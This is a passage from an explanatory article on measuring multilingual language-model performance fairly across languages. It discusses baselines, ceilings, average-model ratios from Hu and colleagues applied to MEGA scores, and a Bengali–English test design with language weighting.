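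Neither figure reliably measures how good a model is. The mediocre model of A from the earlier example extracts 0.68 bits, or 68% of the output entropy, while a perfect model of B extracts 1 bit, or 50%. The perfect model therefore scores higher in bits but lower as a share of output entropy. Dividing the extracted bits by the input signal, which is 1 bit in both datasets, ranks the models correctly, with 68% for the mediocre model and 100% for the perfect one.

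Researchers know the input signal exactly only for invented data. For real data, they have to estimate it by subtracting one cross-entropy from another. Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) did this in *Meaning to Form* to measure how much a word's meaning reveals about its sound in 106 languages. Like cross-mutual information, their estimate may be too high or too low. Dividing by usable information instead would hide any weakness that the whole family of models shares.

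### Ceilings

The last row of the table divides accuracy by the best accuracy that the data allow. A model that reaches the ceiling in every language gets 100% in every language, which is what a comparison of models needs. But C also gets 100%, so a ceiling is most useful together with a baseline:

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A model with 75% on A and 40% on B has corrected scores of 50% and 60%. The raw gap of 35 points in favour of A becomes a 10-point gap in favour of B. On C, the formula divides zero by zero, which indicates that the dataset can't measure what a model has learned from the stem.

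The correction is accurate only if the estimated ceiling is. If a researcher estimated B's ceiling at 60% instead of 50%, the corrected score on B would fall from 60% to 43%, below the score on A. Small errors in the ceiling change the corrected score most when the ceiling is close to the baseline.

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, used a simpler correction. They divided each score by the task's theoretical maximum, or by the best language's score where no maximum was available. This puts different tasks on a common scale but doesn't correct for differences between the languages' datasets. Accuracy has a theoretical maximum of 100%, so a perfect model of language B would score 0.5 and appear to serve that language half as well as possible.

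A ceiling has to come from the same dataset as the score. One candidate is the best score any model has achieved on it, but this hides weaknesses that all the models share. In MultiBLiMP's main results, Gemma 3 27B scored highest of the large multilingual models on Northern Sami, a language of northern Scandinavia, with 72.5%. If that score were the ceiling, Gemma's corrected score would be 100%. But a small Goldfish model trained only on Northern Sami scored 96.9% on the same 2,536 pairs. With 96.9% as the ceiling and 50% as the baseline, Gemma's corrected score is 48%. Without the small model, a researcher might have concluded that the Northern Sami pairs were unusually hard or faulty.

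Human scores avoid this problem because speakers of a language don't share models' weaknesses. But human scores have other drawbacks, including careless annotation, and human agreement can be lower than the best possible score. If B's two remaining endings had probabilities of 70% and 30%, speakers who used them at those rates would match one another 58% of the time, while a model that always chose the more common ending would match them 70% of the time.

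### Measuring models against the average

Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used the average model as the reference point. Their method also deals with the uneven coverage of benchmarks, since few datasets include the same languages. They assumed that the score of model m on task t in language ℓ is a sum:

score = μ + α(ℓ) + β(t) + u(m) + ε

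Here μ is a constant, α depends on the language, β on the task and u on the model, and ε is whatever remains. A statistical program estimates all of them from the scores that exist. Leaving out the model's part gives what Hu and colleagues call the performance potential:

performance potential = μ + α(ℓ) + β(t)

The performance realisation ratio compares a model with it:

performance realisation ratio = score / performance potential

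A ratio of 1 means that the model did as well as an average one would on that task in that language. To measure how evenly a model serves different languages, Hu and colleagues divided the standard deviation of its ratios by their mean. A lower value means a more even model. They also calculated each language's potential on a typical task:

language potential = μ + α(ℓ) + the average of β over tasks

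They applied the method to 1,364 published scores from MEGA, a 2023 benchmark collection, covering 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. For the variants marked below, MEGA first translated the test items into English.

| Model | Mean ratio | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| TULRv6-XXL | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4, items translated | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| mBERT | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| XGLM | 0.73 | 0.10 |
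| text-davinci-003 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| text-davinci-003, items translated | 0.97 | 0.13 |

These models are long out of date, but in their results a better model did not always have more even scores. GPT-4 did slightly better overall than mBERT, a much smaller model that researchers had trained further for each task, but its scores varied more. Translating the items into English made the scores of both OpenAI models in the table more even. XGLM's scores were as even as GPT-4's with translated items, but much lower. Comparisons of variation need some care, because each model's figure covers only the languages and tasks for which it has scores. A model can look even because it was tested on only a few similar languages.

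The method corrected some obvious distortions. Haitian Creole appeared in only one dataset, XCOPA, on which most models did well. The language ranked 10th of 53 by average score but 34th by language potential. The rankings also correlated with results on other benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.87 for the 50 languages shared with the XTREME-R collection.

But language potential, α(ℓ), combines everything that raises or lowers scores in a language, including how hard its test items are. Japanese ranked 49th, just behind Quechua, although models have far more Japanese text to learn from. Because the formula adds separate terms for language and task, it assumes that the difference in difficulty between two tasks is the same number of points in every language. An unusually hard Japanese version of one dataset would therefore lower the estimate for Japanese as a whole. Hu and colleagues suggest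 adding a term for each combination of language and task. This would fit the scores better, but it wouldn't show whether a low value for Japanese on one dataset came from the items or the models.

In the plural tests, dividing a model's score by the average score of all models corrects for the extra variety in B's endings. Suppose models average 80% on A and 40% on B. A perfect model would score 100% and 50%, which gives a ratio of 1.25 on both. But if all models had seen too little of B's language and averaged 30% on B, a model that scored 30% would get a ratio of 1, although it was 20 points below what the data allow. This follows from Hu and colleagues' definition of potential as what a model can achieve given the current state of the field. The ratio is suitable for finding models whose developers neglected a language more than others did, but it can't detect neglect by the whole field.

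### A complete comparison

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model answers questions worse in Bengali than in English. The most informative design has two sets of questions, one written in each language, and translates both. MultiLoKo has this structure for every language it pairs with English. With invented scores, the results might be these:

| | Asked in Bengali | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
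| Questions written in Bengali | 30% | 36% |
| Questions written in English | 28% | 52% |

Comparing only local scores would show a gap of 22 points (52 − 30). Changing only the language of the questions raises the score by 6 points on the Bengali set and 24 on the English set, an average of 15. Changing only the set of questions lowers the score by 2 points in Bengali and raises it by 16 in English, an average increase of 7. The two averages always add up to the local gap, and here about two-thirds of the gap is associated with the language and one-third with the questions. The 7 points still combine the effects of the questions' difficulty and the model's knowledge of each region.

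Both groups of writers should follow the same instructions. Their questions should have the same mix of names, numbers and dates as answers, and their topics should be equally well known, as far as page views can show. Translators should work in both directions, and a second translator should check the translations without knowing which questions the model failed. The prompts and scoring rules also need checking in each language. In MultiLoKo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because the scoring program couldn't read its answers.

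For each of the four cells, the developer then needs several estimates:

- the score for giving the most common answer of the right type without reading the question;
- a ceiling, from several native speakers who answer a random sample with the source article in front of them;
- the acceptable variants of each answer, collected with equal effort in both languages;
- the variation in the model's own answers, from asking each question about ten times;
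- the scores of other models, including one trained mainly on Bengali if it exists.

Asking the same questions in both languages also gives a more precise estimate of the gap. If the model gets 20% of 1,000 questions right in only one of the languages, the margin of error is about 2.8 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions and scores near 50%, it is about 4.4 points. If the model's probabilities are public, the developer can add summed surprisal, but only for the translated pairs, because *Apples to Apples?* supports its use only for texts with the same meaning.

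The results should include the raw scores, baselines and ceilings as well as any corrected score, so that readers can see how much the correction changed. Item-level results let others check the translations and try different ceilings. If the developer extends the test to many languages and reports one overall score, that score also depends on how the languages are weighted. Blasi and colleagues weight each language by its number of speakers raised to a power τ, so τ = 1 weights languages in proportion to their speakers and τ = 0 weights them equally. If a model scores 0.9 in a language with 100 million speakers and 0.3 in one with 1 million, the average is 0.89 with τ = 1 and 0.6 with τ = 0.

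Few developers will be able to afford all of this. Cheaper designs support narrower claims.

| Design | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Different items, raw scores | One model is better than another in this language, or has improved in it |
| Different items, scores relative to the average model | This model neglects the language more than other models do |
| Different items, with a baseline and human ceiling for each language | The model comes closer to the attainable score on one language's test than on the other's |
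| The same items, with checked translations | The model handles this content worse in one language |
| Items from both languages, each asked in both | So much of the local gap goes with the language and so much with the questions |
| Models trained from scratch on equal content and tested on parallel text | Models of this design predict one language's version of the text less well, even after equal training |
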